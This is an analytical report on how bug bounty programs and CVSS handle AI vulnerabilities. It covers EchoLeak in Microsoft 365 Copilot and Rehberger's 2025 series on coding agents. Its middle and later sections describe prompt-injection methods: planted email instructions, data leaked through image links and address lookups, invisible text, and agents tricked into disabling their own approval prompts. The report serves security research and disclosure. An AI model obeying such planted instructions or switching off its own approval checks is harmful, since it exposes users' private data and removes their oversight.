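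In HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, the bug hunter Justin Gardner says that companies' use of AI in their business functions "has just skyrocketed in the past year", and he thinks many of the vulnerabilities come from that use. He places the security boundary at the point where a company exposes data to the AI, because an attacker may always find wording more persuasive than the company's own instructions. HackerOne adds that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to data and tools, makes such connections much easier to build.

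This explanation is partly an inference, because Piao and colleagues don't match each vendor's reasons to what its product could do at the time. Some vendors may have refused these reports simply because they expected too many of them. But the explanation fits the counts, since no policy in the study excludes a flaw defined as access to data.

Only 5% of vendors accept reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, yet such content makes up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors. The 41% is probably too high, because incident databases rely heavily on news coverage, which favours outrageous chatbot answers over quietly patched data leaks. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these incidents through separate safety channels, even if they don't treat them as vulnerabilities. This would help more with dangerous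 errors, such as those that lead someone to buy a recalled heater, than with minor ones, such as those that lead someone to book the wrong hotel.

### How policies changed from 2018 to August 2025

Piao and colleagues compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 changes to the AI provisions, across 46 vendors. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded attacks on its AI systems.

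The second is harder to date. Asana, which makes project management software, added a note that it would consider prompt injection reports. The paper dates the note to March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another. Both dates look too early, because the term "prompt injection" only came into use in 2022. Asana may have added the note later to a page from 2020.

Only three vendors changed their policies in 2021 and 2022. Changes became more frequent after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Seven vendors changed their policies in 2023, at least twenty did in 2024, and more than fifteen did in the first eight months of 2025. Seven of the vendors that made changes in 2025 were addressing AI flaws for the first time.

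Vendors used these changes to widen their scope more often than to narrow it. About 38% of the changes added products or types of flaw, while 19% added exclusions. Some vendors did both as they learned what researchers would send them. In 2023, for example, five companies began accepting AI reports or widened their rules, and four set out exclusions, such as extracting a system prompt or getting a chatbot to talk off-topic. Microsoft made more changes than any other vendor, mainly to its rewards. Exclusions can be temporary. The bank Nubank describes reports about its language model applications as "temporarily out of scope".

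Vendors typically started by naming the AI products researchers could test, and only later worked out rewards and types of flaw. By the end of the study, 33 programs published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. No program offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional flaws.

Vendors' policies lagged behind the research, much more for some attacks than for others. Academics published the first model extraction attack, which copies a model by studying its answers, in 2016, but no vendor in the study put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors responded to prompt injection much faster, probably because anyone with a browser could try it.

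### What HackerOne's figures count

Reports rose as vendors opened their programs. According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), valid reports of prompt injection increased by 540% in the year to June 2025, and valid AI reports of all kinds by 210%. HackerOne gives no absolute number for prompt injection, so the increase could be from 10 reports to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400.

The number of reports can grow without a growth in vulnerabilities, for example when more programs cover AI. The number of HackerOne programs that had AI in scope, or had received a valid AI report, rose by 270% to 1,121. That is 3.7 times the earlier number, while valid AI reports grew to 3.1 times theirs, so the average program received about 16% fewer. Prompt injection reports grew to 6.4 times their earlier number, or about 1.7 times per program.

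More people were also looking for vulnerabilities in AI products. The share of surveyed researchers who focused on these products rose from 9% to 19%. Total rewards for valid AI reports rose by 339%, which is about 40% more per report. More researchers and higher rewards would probably lead to more discoveries, whether or not the products contained more vulnerabilities.

HackerOne's total also depends partly on the vendors' rules, because a report counts as "valid" only if it passes triage. If a vendor used to close prompt injections as informational and now accepts them, the total can rise even though researchers send in the same reports. Some of the 540% may reflect the policy changes that Piao and colleagues traced, but HackerOne's data can't show how much.

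The next edition leaves the trend unclear. HackerOne (2026) says that valid AI reports grew by 222% over two years, barely more than the previous edition's figure for one year. HackerOne seems to have changed what it counts, so the two figures may not mean that growth almost stopped. Its chief executive told Help Net Security that the number of programs with AI in scope had doubled in two years (Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026)), whereas the earlier edition reported that it had nearly quadrupled in one.

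Over the two years, valid reports of system prompt leakage rose by 557% and of misinformation by 455%. Microsoft's table gives neither a severity rating unless it has some further security impact. These percentages may also start from very small numbers, but they show that at least some vendors on HackerOne accept findings that Microsoft would close.

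## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: how the standard formula scores a prompt injection

Vendors disagree about leaked system prompts and misleading answers, but Microsoft rated the EchoLeak vulnerability Critical. EchoLeak was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of the assistant, and closely resembled Finding C. A stranger's email could make Copilot send an employee's private data to the stranger. Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a government catalogue that adds its own analysis to CVE records, used the same formula and scored it 7.5.

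### One email and no click

Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The fix therefore took between 90 and 150 days, depending on the exact dates in those months. Aim Labs and Microsoft both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June.

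Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the user's emails and files for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email, the instructions would be in the same context as the employee's private documents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attacker could extract any data from that context.

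Willison's blog entry *11th June 2025* (2025) places EchoLeak in a family of attacks already seen in a dozen products that combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. In the usual version, the model puts private data into the address of a link, and the data leaves when the user clicks. EchoLeak didn't need the click because Copilot's answer could include an image, and a browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the answer.

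*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes a chain of bypasses that defeated several of Microsoft's defences, including its classifier for injected instructions and its removal of links. The attacker had to send only one email and needed no account at the victim's company. But the attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question, which affects the score.

The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that Microsoft had addressed the flaw before disclosing it, that customers didn't have to do anything, and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* attributes a stronger statement to Microsoft, that attackers did not access sensitive user data. The weaker statement is easier to defend, because a theft through EchoLeak would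 have looked much like an employee asking a question and a browser loading a picture, and outsiders can't check how thoroughly Microsoft searched its records. The default configuration was vulnerable, as the Windows Central headline points out, so customers hadn't caused the risk through careless setup.

### Publication when there is nothing to install

In the library example, publishing the flaw lets libraries know they need to install the update, but it may also help attackers target those that delay. Publishing EchoLeak had neither effect. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, tags the flaw as belonging to an exclusively hosted service, meaning one that runs only on the vendor's computers. Every customer got the fix when Microsoft changed its servers. Microsoft still added EchoLeak to its June list of monthly security fixes, bringing the total to 68, though customers had nothing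 to install.

Publishing a flaw in a hosted product has other uses. Customers who learn that their data was exposed for months can look for signs of theft and reconsider what they let the assistant read. Makers of similar assistants can test their own products for the same attack route. Other researchers can try to get around the fix, as Radware did after OpenAI blocked ShadowLeak.

Publishing the details before the fix would have been more dangerous than usual, because no customer could have patched the flaw and the attack would have worked against all of them. But a warning without details might have led a bank or a law firm to restrict Copilot for a few months.

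Severity scores also fit hosted products awkwardly, because a flaw can still score high after the vendor has fixed it for everyone. CVSS has optional temporal metrics, which adjust a score as circumstances change. Microsoft marked EchoLeak's exploit code as unproven and its fix as official. Those ratings multiply the base score of 9.3 by 0.91 and 0.95, which gives 8.1 after rounding up. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows the same result for another Copilot flaw with identical metrics.

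An automated forecast called EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, about 18 months after EchoLeak was fixed, GCVE showed an EPSS estimate of 7.2% for it, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities. Although companies have nothing to fix, one that sorts its fixes by these estimates would put EchoLeak near the top of its list.

### The eight base metrics

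FIRST, the US non-profit that maintains CVSS, intends the base score to reflect a vulnerability's lasting characteristics and a reasonable worst case. In version 3.1, which Microsoft and NVD both used, the scorer answers eight questions. The formula turns seven of the answers into numbers and uses the eighth, Scope, to choose between two equations.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Values | Microsoft | NVD |
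|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 | Low | Low |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 | None | None |
| User Interaction | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 | None | None |
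| Scope | Whether the harm crosses into something under separate access control | Unchanged, Changed | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information the attacker obtains | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | High | High |
| Integrity | How much information the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | Low | None |
| Availability | How far the attacker can stop the product working | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | None | None |

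If Scope is Changed, Low and High privileges count as 0.68 and 0.5 instead, but that doesn't affect EchoLeak.

EchoLeak's attack complexity is rated low, even though the attack chained several bypasses, because FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker already knows the weakness and the product's default defences. Reusing the chain takes much less skill than discovering it did.

### Calculating 9.3 and 7.5

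The formula calculates how easy the attack is (exploitability) and how much harm it does (impact), and adds the two. Microsoft and NVD gave the same first four answers, so they got the same exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The impact calculation begins with a sub-score (ISS) that combines the three kinds of loss, so that each further loss adds less than it would alone:

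ISS = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)

- Microsoft: 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568
- NVD: 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56

Scope then determines how the sub-score becomes an impact:

- Microsoft (Changed): 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717
- NVD (Unchanged): 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Finally, the scorer adds impact and exploitability, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if Scope is Changed, and rounds up to the next tenth. No score can exceed 10.

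- Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3
- NVD: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5

Under FIRST's scale, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High and scores from 9.0 are Critical. Changing one disputed answer at a time shows how much each contributes to the gap:

| | Integrity None | Integrity Low |
|---|---|---|
| Scope Unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope Changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

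Scope matters more, but neither answer alone makes EchoLeak Critical. Microsoft needed both.

FIRST's working group set the constants by sorting real vulnerabilities into severity classes, then working with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those classes. The constants therefore don't measure harm directly. The group accepted errors of up to 0.5. In FIRST's example, a combination of answers that the group expected to be High can score from 6.6 to 9.3, a range that includes both of EchoLeak's scores. A 9.3 is therefore weaker evidence of a Critical flaw than it looks, though this doesn't prove that the group would have called EchoLeak High.

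### Which boundary did EchoLeak cross?

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/10/2025* (2025) gives its reasons. NVD could not tell whether Scope had changed, because it could identify no security boundary that the attack crossed, and it found no effect on integrity. These answers are reasonable given Microsoft's public description, a single sentence saying that "AI command injection" allowed an attacker to disclose information over a network.

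With the full details of the attack, Scope is harder to decide. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism that controls who can access what, and Scope changes when the harm reaches something that a different authority manages. Microsoft 365's permissions govern both Copilot and the mailbox, and Copilot reads what the employee may read, which favours Unchanged. But FIRST treats a database as part of an application if only that application uses it, and a mailbox has other uses, which favours Changed.

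Aim Labs called its technique an "LLM Scope Violation". Its researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, argued that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. They were describing a boundary that should exist, but FIRST's definition concerns boundaries that some mechanism enforces. Nothing reliably enforces a boundary between a stranger's email and a private file once both are in the model's context. A strict scorer could therefore choose the lower value, oddly treating the flaw as less severe because the product had no boundary to cross.

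Microsoft may have rated the integrity impact Low because the attacker controlled part of Copilot's answer. If so, its CVSS score included a kind of harm that Microsoft's severity table does not rate when it is the only effect.

The dispute probably made little difference to Microsoft's own rating. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) describes a later Copilot flaw for which Microsoft chose the same base metrics that NVD had chosen for EchoLeak. That flaw scored 7.5, and Microsoft still rated it Critical. Another Copilot injection, described in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), required user interaction and scored 7.1, and Microsoft rated it Important. The scores differ by only 0.4, so Microsoft's rule about whether the victim has to act explains the two ratings better than CVSS does. The scores matter more to customers who use them to sort vulnerabilities from many vendors.

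### Whether asking a question is user interaction

Microsoft and NVD both scored EchoLeak's user interaction as None, which is also debatable. FIRST reserves None for attacks that work without interaction from any user. The employee had to ask Copilot something, and on a literal reading that counts as interaction.

The case for scoring User Interaction as None is that the employee did nothing unusual and had no chance to notice the attack. But NVD's report on Microsoft's scores shows that it changed None to Required for another flaw, CVE-2025-30386, because it had identified web browsing, link clicking or opening files. Browsing the web is about as ordinary as asking an assistant a question, so the fact that the employee did nothing unusual may not be enough to justify None.

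If both organizations had chosen Required, exploitability would have fallen from 3.887 to 2.835. Microsoft's score would have dropped to 8.2 (High) and NVD's to 6.5 (Medium). Scorers who agree on every technical detail of EchoLeak could therefore rate it Medium, High or Critical.

### What the formula leaves out

CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate. Attack Complexity is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success and High if success depends on conditions beyond their control, which could include a model's random choice of words. Choosing High would have reduced Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5, but the reduction would be the same whether the attack worked 90% of the time or 1%. The success rate can also change whenever the vendor updates the model, while FIRST expects base metrics to stay constant.

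The base score also doesn't reflect what each customer lets the assistant access. FIRST tells scorers to assume whatever configuration the attack needs. Customers can then adjust the score with environmental metrics. Starting from NVD's answers, a company whose Copilot can read only canteen menus and room bookings could lower the confidentiality loss to Low and get 5.3. A law firm could mark confidentiality as especially important, which multiplies the confidentiality value of 0.56 by 1.5 and raises the score to 9.3. The difference between these two customers' scores is more than twice the gap between Microsoft's score and NVD's.

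CVSS can partly account for what an assistant may read. It is less useful for what an agent may do, because it has only three levels of integrity impact to cover permissions as different as moving a meeting and paying an invoice. Vendors also typically publish only the base score, and customers of a hosted service may not hear of the flaw until after the fix, when an adjusted score no longer helps with any urgent decision.

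Misleading answers are even harder to score. FIRST defines integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", which seems to cover Finding B, the summary that omits a heater's safety recall. But its descriptions of Low and High impact refer to modifying data, and the planted text doesn't modify any stored data. If the scorer chooses None, the score is 0, because the formula returns 0 when there is no impact. With Low integrity impact and a user who has to ask for the summary, the score is 4.3, or Medium. High integrity impact gives 6.5.

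According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a flaw with no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability should not have a CVE record, so the choice between None and Low decides whether Finding B is a vulnerability at all. Either way, the fire that the recalled heater might cause doesn't affect the score, because FIRST puts threats to life and property outside CVSS.

If a scorer accepts that an attacker has seriously altered information, the formula gives the alteration the same weight as theft. The Copilot tampering flaw listed by Intruder has High integrity loss and no confidentiality loss. NVD's assessment of EchoLeak is the reverse, and both flaws score 7.5.

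### What CVSS 4.0 changes

CVSS 4.0 removes Scope. Scorers instead rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately for the vulnerable system and for any subsequent system that the attack reaches, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. For EchoLeak, they would still have to decide whether the mailbox is part of Copilot or a separate system, but they could record the stolen mail either way.

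The new version also divides user interaction into none, passive and active. Asking Copilot an ordinary question would fit passive well, so scorers would not have to either ignore the question or treat it like a serious lapse. Another new metric, Attack Requirements, covers attacks that may have to be repeated against the same target. This suits prompt injection better, but the metric still records a yes-or-no answer rather than a success rate.

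Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* has four groups of metrics: Base, Threat, Environmental and Supplemental. A vendor could use the Supplemental group, which includes human safety, to warn that a false answer might injure someone, but this wouldn't change the score. GCVE's record for EchoLeak contains only version 3.1 scores, so there is no public version 4.0 score yet to resolve the dispute.

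### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web security risks, is developing a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). In mid-2026, the security vendor Spektion (2026) still listed the version as 0.8 and described the system as early-stage.

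To calculate an AIVSS score, the scorer starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score and rates ten factors that could make the flaw more dangerous in an agent. The scorer uses these ratings and a threat multiplier to calculate an Agentic AI Risk Score, then combines the risk score with the base score and applies a mitigation factor for the protections already in place.

AIVSS is based on what OWASP calls amplification, the idea that an agent can multiply the effect of an ordinary vulnerability. It is designed to reflect what the agent can access and do, which addresses the main weakness of a CVSS base score.

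OWASP also lists ten core risks for agents, starting with those its experts considered most severe. Misuse of tools comes first and violation of access controls second. Manipulation of the agent's goals and instructions, the closest entry to prompt injection, comes last. The order resembles Microsoft's approach, in which Microsoft judges an injection by its consequences. OWASP acknowledges that the categories overlap, and EchoLeak would fit several of them.

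AIVSS wouldn't settle the argument over EchoLeak, though, because it requires a CVSS 4.0 score first, and any disagreement about that score would carry over into the result. OWASP's document also includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. Ordinal ratings rank things without measuring the distance between them. A scorer may be sure that some autonomy is riskier than none, and full autonomy riskier still, without knowing whether the two steps add equal risk. Arithmetic on such ratings gives a precise-looking number that depends partly on the values the designers chose.

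### Scales based on outcomes

Bug bounty platforms offer a simpler approach. Bugcrowd defines its Critical priority class partly by results such as financial theft, so a triager can compare what the attacker achieved with a list of examples. In EchoLeak, an outsider obtained a company's private data by sending an email. The triager can call that severe without deciding where Copilot's security boundary lies.

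The disadvantage of a broad class is that it doesn't help much in deciding which of its members to fix first. For a vendor with 50 Critical reports, success rates and the number of exposed customers would be useful for that. As with Microsoft's table, a flaw can also look minor because nobody has yet built the rest of the attack.

Even a simple impact rating can change within days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds brief assessments to CVE records, covering whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attackers could automate its exploitation, and whether its technical impact is partial or total. CISA rated EchoLeak's impact as partial on 11 June 2025, according to the record history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). GCVE shows that the rating was total by 14 June. Aim Labs had published its account in the meantime, so CISA may have learned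 more about the flaw.

### Whether more factors make scores less consistent

The main objection to systems like AIVSS is that each extra subjective factor gives scorers something else to disagree about. There is some evidence that they already disagree about the existing factors. In its report, NVD compares its answers with Microsoft's for 40 Microsoft vulnerabilities. They matched on 81.3% of metrics, but agreed on all eight metrics for only 7 of the 40 vulnerabilities (17.5%).

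This is about what we would expect if scorers had an independent 81.3% chance of agreeing on each metric (0.813^8 is 19%). With ten more factors at the same rate of agreement, the chance of complete agreement would fall to about 2%. That figure overstates the problem, since scorers can disagree on a factor or two and still reach similar totals, and OWASP provides a rubric that may make its factors easier to judge. Still, anyone proposing ten more factors should first test whether scorers can apply them consistently.

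Two raters can also reach similar scores while disagreeing on the answers behind them. For CVE-2025-49741, Microsoft judged that the attack needed user interaction and that it changed Scope, and NVD disagreed on both. The two differences nearly cancelled out, so Microsoft's answers give 7.4 and NVD's give 7.5. With EchoLeak, both of NVD's changes lowered the score.

The disagreement over Scope has little to do with AI. Microsoft chose Changed for 12 of the 40 vulnerabilities, and NVD rejected all 12, giving the same reason each time. Part of the gap between their EchoLeak scores therefore reflects a consistent difference between the two organizations, which CVSS 4.0 may reduce by removing Scope.

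The report is an imperfect test of the formula because Microsoft and NVD have different information. Microsoft knows how its products work, while NVD may have to rely on a brief public description. When a vendor withholds details, NVD's policy is to assume a worst case. For several other flaws in the comparison, it raised the integrity or availability loss to High because it saw no stated limit. This makes it hard to tell whether the scores differ because the scorers disagree about the metrics or because they know different things.

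Vendors could reduce that second problem without a new scoring system. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers behind it, but not the reasons for those answers. If Microsoft had added a sentence naming the boundary that EchoLeak crossed, NVD could have judged whether that boundary counted.

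## The August 2025 series of disclosures and the dispute over what counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft and NVD disagreed about how severe EchoLeak was, but both accepted that it was a vulnerability. In August 2025, two months after EchoLeak was disclosed, Johann Rehberger published a month-long series of reports, and vendors disagreed about whether the problems he described were vulnerabilities at all. The series, announced in Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), mostly covered coding agents, which read and edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, on products including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Devin, Cursor and Windsurf.

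Rehberger found vulnerabilities in every coding agent he reviewed and reported them privately to the vendors. Some vendors fixed them within days, others did nothing for months, and a few stopped answering him. He chose the products himself, so the series doesn't measure how well vendors respond in general. But their responses are unusually easy to compare, because he sent similar reports to many vendors within a few months.

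### How the attacks worked

In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) summarised the first 15 posts and found the same three steps in most of them: a prompt injection, a confused deputy and an automatic action. Rehberger calls these steps the "AI Kill Chain".

Suppose a programmer downloads a stranger's project and asks an agent to explain one of the files. A comment in the file contains instructions, and the agent follows them. Because the agent has the programmer's permissions, it can open a file of passwords that the stranger could not reach. It then sends the passwords out without asking the programmer. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

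Most of these products asked for approval before some actions, and Rehberger looked for actions they had left out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked before running most commands but ran a list of apparently harmless ones without asking. Some of those commands looked up internet addresses, and a lookup can carry stolen data to an attacker's server as part of the address. GitHub Copilot could edit a project's files without asking, including a settings file with an option that turned off all approvals.

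Jules prepares a plan and asks the user to approve it, which Rehberger considered good design. But in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules*, he showed that the agent could read an attacker's text and leak a file before proposing a plan. Jules also went ahead with a plan if the user didn't respond, at first after 30 seconds and later after two minutes.

Other researchers soon found a variation in which a prompt-injected agent triggers ordinary features of the code editor around it. The Hacker News (2025) describes about 30 such flaws, collectively called IDEsaster. Vendors therefore have to check both what the agent can do directly and what the editor does with the agent's work.

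### Five reports and what became of them

These five reports, all from 2025, had very different outcomes. Willison gives the publication dates of the first 15 posts. The dates marked "about" are estimates based on the assumption that Rehberger kept publishing one post a day after that.

| Product and flaw | Reported | Vendor's response | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code leaks data through address lookups | 26 May | Fixed by 6 June, with a CVE identifier | 11 August |
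| GitHub Copilot turns off its own approvals | 29 June | Fixed on 12 August, with a CVE identifier | 12 August |
| Amazon Q Developer runs a stranger's commands | 4 July | Fixed on 17 July, without a CVE identifier | About 19 August |
| Amazon Q Developer follows invisible text | 5 July | AWS fixed its product by 8 August, but Anthropic apparently won't change the model | About 20 August |
| Cline leaks data through images | 29 May | No answer about the flaw | About 27 August |

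Anthropic handled the report it received much as the library vendor would have. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, the company quickly rated the flaw 7.1 (High) and fixed it within 11 days. Claude Code updates itself, so most users would have had the fix long before Rehberger published.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, took 44 days. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* says that Microsoft reproduced the attack, asked follow-up questions and a few weeks later told Rehberger that it was already tracking the issue. At least two other researchers had also found it.

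STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) gives the Copilot flaw a CVSS score of 7.8 and a Microsoft rating of Important, even though an attacker could use it to take over the programmer's whole computer. EchoLeak, which mainly exposed data, got a higher score and rating. The Copilot flaw scored lower because Microsoft classed the attack as local and requiring user interaction. If Microsoft had classed it as a network attack requiring no user interaction, as it did EchoLeak, the flaw would have scored 9.8.

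In both attacks, the victim only had to ask the assistant an ordinary question. But an email arrives whether or not the employee wants it, while a programmer has to bring the stranger's file into a project. That is a reasonable basis for rating the file attack somewhat lower, although programmers routinely bring in strangers' files.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) fixed the command flaw in Amazon Q, a coding agent with over a million downloads, in 13 days. It then asked Rehberger to delay publication so it could assign a CVE identifier. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, he waited about four weeks, and AWS then decided that the attack "first requires system compromise" and didn't qualify for one. Rehberger couldn't tell what this meant. Perhaps AWS assumed that an intruder had to place the malicious file on the computer, but a programmer could have downloaded it with a project.

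AWS notified its customers on 7 October, 82 days after the fix, in a bulletin titled *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). In it, AWS credits Rehberger, recommends upgrading, and stresses that the attack needs "intentional access to a malicious file". But the programmer only intends to read the file, and has no reason to expect that reading it will run the attacker's commands.

FireTail later used the same kind of invisible text on Gemini. Amazon Q runs on Anthropic's Claude models, which can also read the hidden characters. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger writes that, as far as he knows, Anthropic doesn't intend to change this, which leaves the problem to every company that builds on the models. AWS told him it had resolved the issue in its own product and would not publish an advisory. The newest Claude models sometimes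 refused Rehberger's hidden instructions, which may help explain why Claude resisted FireTail's version of the attack.

Cline's developers never discussed the flaw with Rehberger. After 35 days without an answer, someone opened a public ticket complaining that nobody was looking at security reports. The developers closed the ticket the same day but still didn't respond to the reports, according to Embrace The Red's *Cline*. Cline now has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* page, so a researcher today would know where to send a report.

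Other vendors acknowledged a report and then stopped responding. Cognition, which makes Devin, received one on 6 April and still had not answered Rehberger's questions about a fix when he published Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* 124 days later. Windsurf's makers also acknowledged the findings in Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* and then stopped responding. The security firm HiddenLayer (2025) contacted Windsurf separately on 1 August, got no reply, and published on 17 October.

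In the Windsurf and Cline posts, Rehberger showed the attacks but left out the injected text because the flaws were still unfixed. He also told Cline's users how to reduce their exposure. Willison thinks vendors mostly left flaws unfixed when fixing them would have made the product much less useful. That may explain some of the inaction, but it doesn't explain unanswered emails, since replying takes little effort.

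### The same flaw with and without a CVE identifier

Amazon Q had the same address-lookup flaw as Claude Code. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), a set of conference slides, points out that AWS fixed it on 29 July 2025 but gave it no CVE identifier. A company comparing the two products by searching the CVE catalogue would have found the flaw only under Claude Code and might well have concluded that Amazon Q was safer, when the main difference was that Anthropic had kept a better public record.

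AWS has since become more willing to assign identifiers. It assigned one to a flaw in Kiro, its other coding tool, that let crafted instructions run commands on a programmer's computer (AWS, 2026). AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* covers two more flaws in the software behind the Amazon Q plugins. AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) has "via Prompt Injection" in its title.

### Thacker: the vulnerability is the missing control

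Joseph Thacker argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025) that triagers make mistakes because they name these flaws after the injection. Thacker hunts for bugs in AI products and used to consider prompt injection a vulnerability that vendors could fix.

Thacker assumes that vendors may be unable to prevent injections. They should tell the model to ignore instructions in emails, but attackers can usually get around that. He also assumes that an injection does harm only through something the application lets the model do. The application's developers can control those actions with ordinary engineering. He concludes that in around 95% of cases, by his own estimate, the injection merely delivers the attack, and the vulnerability is the control that the developers left out.

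Thacker illustrates this with an assistant that reads a user's email. A malicious email might get the assistant to include an image whose address contains private data, mail a summary to the attacker, or leak the data by opening a web page. These emails can be nearly identical, but each attack needs a different fix. Developers can stop the application from loading images from unknown sites, require the user to approve outgoing mail, and restrict which web addresses the assistant may open.

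This affects how bounty programs handle duplicates. Thacker complains that some programs merge reports because they all mention "prompt injection". Merging the three email reports would deny two finders their rewards and, as with Miggo's calendar attack on Gemini, could leave an attack route open. Flaws with separate causes should be reported and fixed separately, so Thacker advises researchers to identify the missing control in the title, as in "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

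The August cases mostly support him. Anthropic and AWS made their agents ask the user for approval before running the commands that Rehberger had abused, rather than making them recognise every malicious comment.

But adding a missing control can also take several attempts. While Microsoft was working on the Copilot flaw, Rehberger warned the company that the agent could write to other files with similar results. In November 2025 Ari Marzuk, who had also found the original flaw, said in a post that he had bypassed the fix and that Microsoft had released another one. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces the post.

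AWS had similar problems with Kiro. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, Rehberger reported on the day of its release, 15 July 2025, that an injection could make it change its own settings and run commands, and AWS fixed this within about three weeks. The flaw that received an identifier in 2026 involved writing to another sensitive file. In July, Fishbein (2026) described an attack in which hidden text on a web page made Kiro rewrite its configuration and run code without a suspicious approval request. Still, engineers can stop the agent from writing to the limited number of files that can start a program in an editor, while they can't list every sentence that might make a model follow an attacker's instructions.

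Thacker makes an exception for applications in which the answer itself does the damage. His example is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. If an attacker plants text in the logs that makes the analyst ignore a break-in, the only control the developers could add is to have a person check every log, which would defeat the purpose of the product. Thacker would call this injection a vulnerability, even though the vendor can only reduce the risk and accept what remains.

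Finding B, the summary that omits a heater's safety recall, has the same structure. The assistant takes no action that the vendor could block, and a shopper would have to read every page to check the summary, which defeats its purpose. Thacker limits his exception to critical decisions made without oversight, and choosing a heater may not qualify. But if a missed recall can cause a fire, his argument is a better reason to treat Finding B as a vulnerability than Microsoft's table is to leave it unrated.

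### Bargury: private reports give false assurance

In April 2025 Michael Bargury, another security researcher, had questioned whether researchers should report successful injections privately at all. The argument in mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* runs roughly as follows:

1. Private disclosure helps when the vendor can fix the vulnerability.
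2. Vendors can't fix prompt injection. They can block one prompt, but another will work, often on the same day.
3. When a vendor calls the problem fixed, users relax, although an attacker who takes control of their agent can still do anything that the agent can do.
4. How much an agent can do is a trade-off between power and risk, and users can't judge it without vivid examples of what goes wrong.

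Bargury concludes that researchers should treat a successful prompt like a new piece of malware. Security firms share each new virus quickly so that everyone can defend against it, rather than privately reporting it to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Nobody claims that a virus is "fixed" because one version is on a blocklist.

One objection is that publishing working prompts helps attackers, and Bargury's own comparison with malware strengthens it. He notes that security firms share a malware file's hash rather than the file itself. The hash is a short fingerprint that lets others recognise the file but not run it. A prompt has no useful equivalent, because changing one word changes the hash while the attack may still work. To warn others about a prompt, a researcher has to publish either the prompt or a description of what it does.

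A published prompt may also endanger users of other products. Rehberger found that the same injected text often works on several agents, so publishing a prompt that one vendor has blocked could still help attackers exploit products whose vendors have not blocked it.

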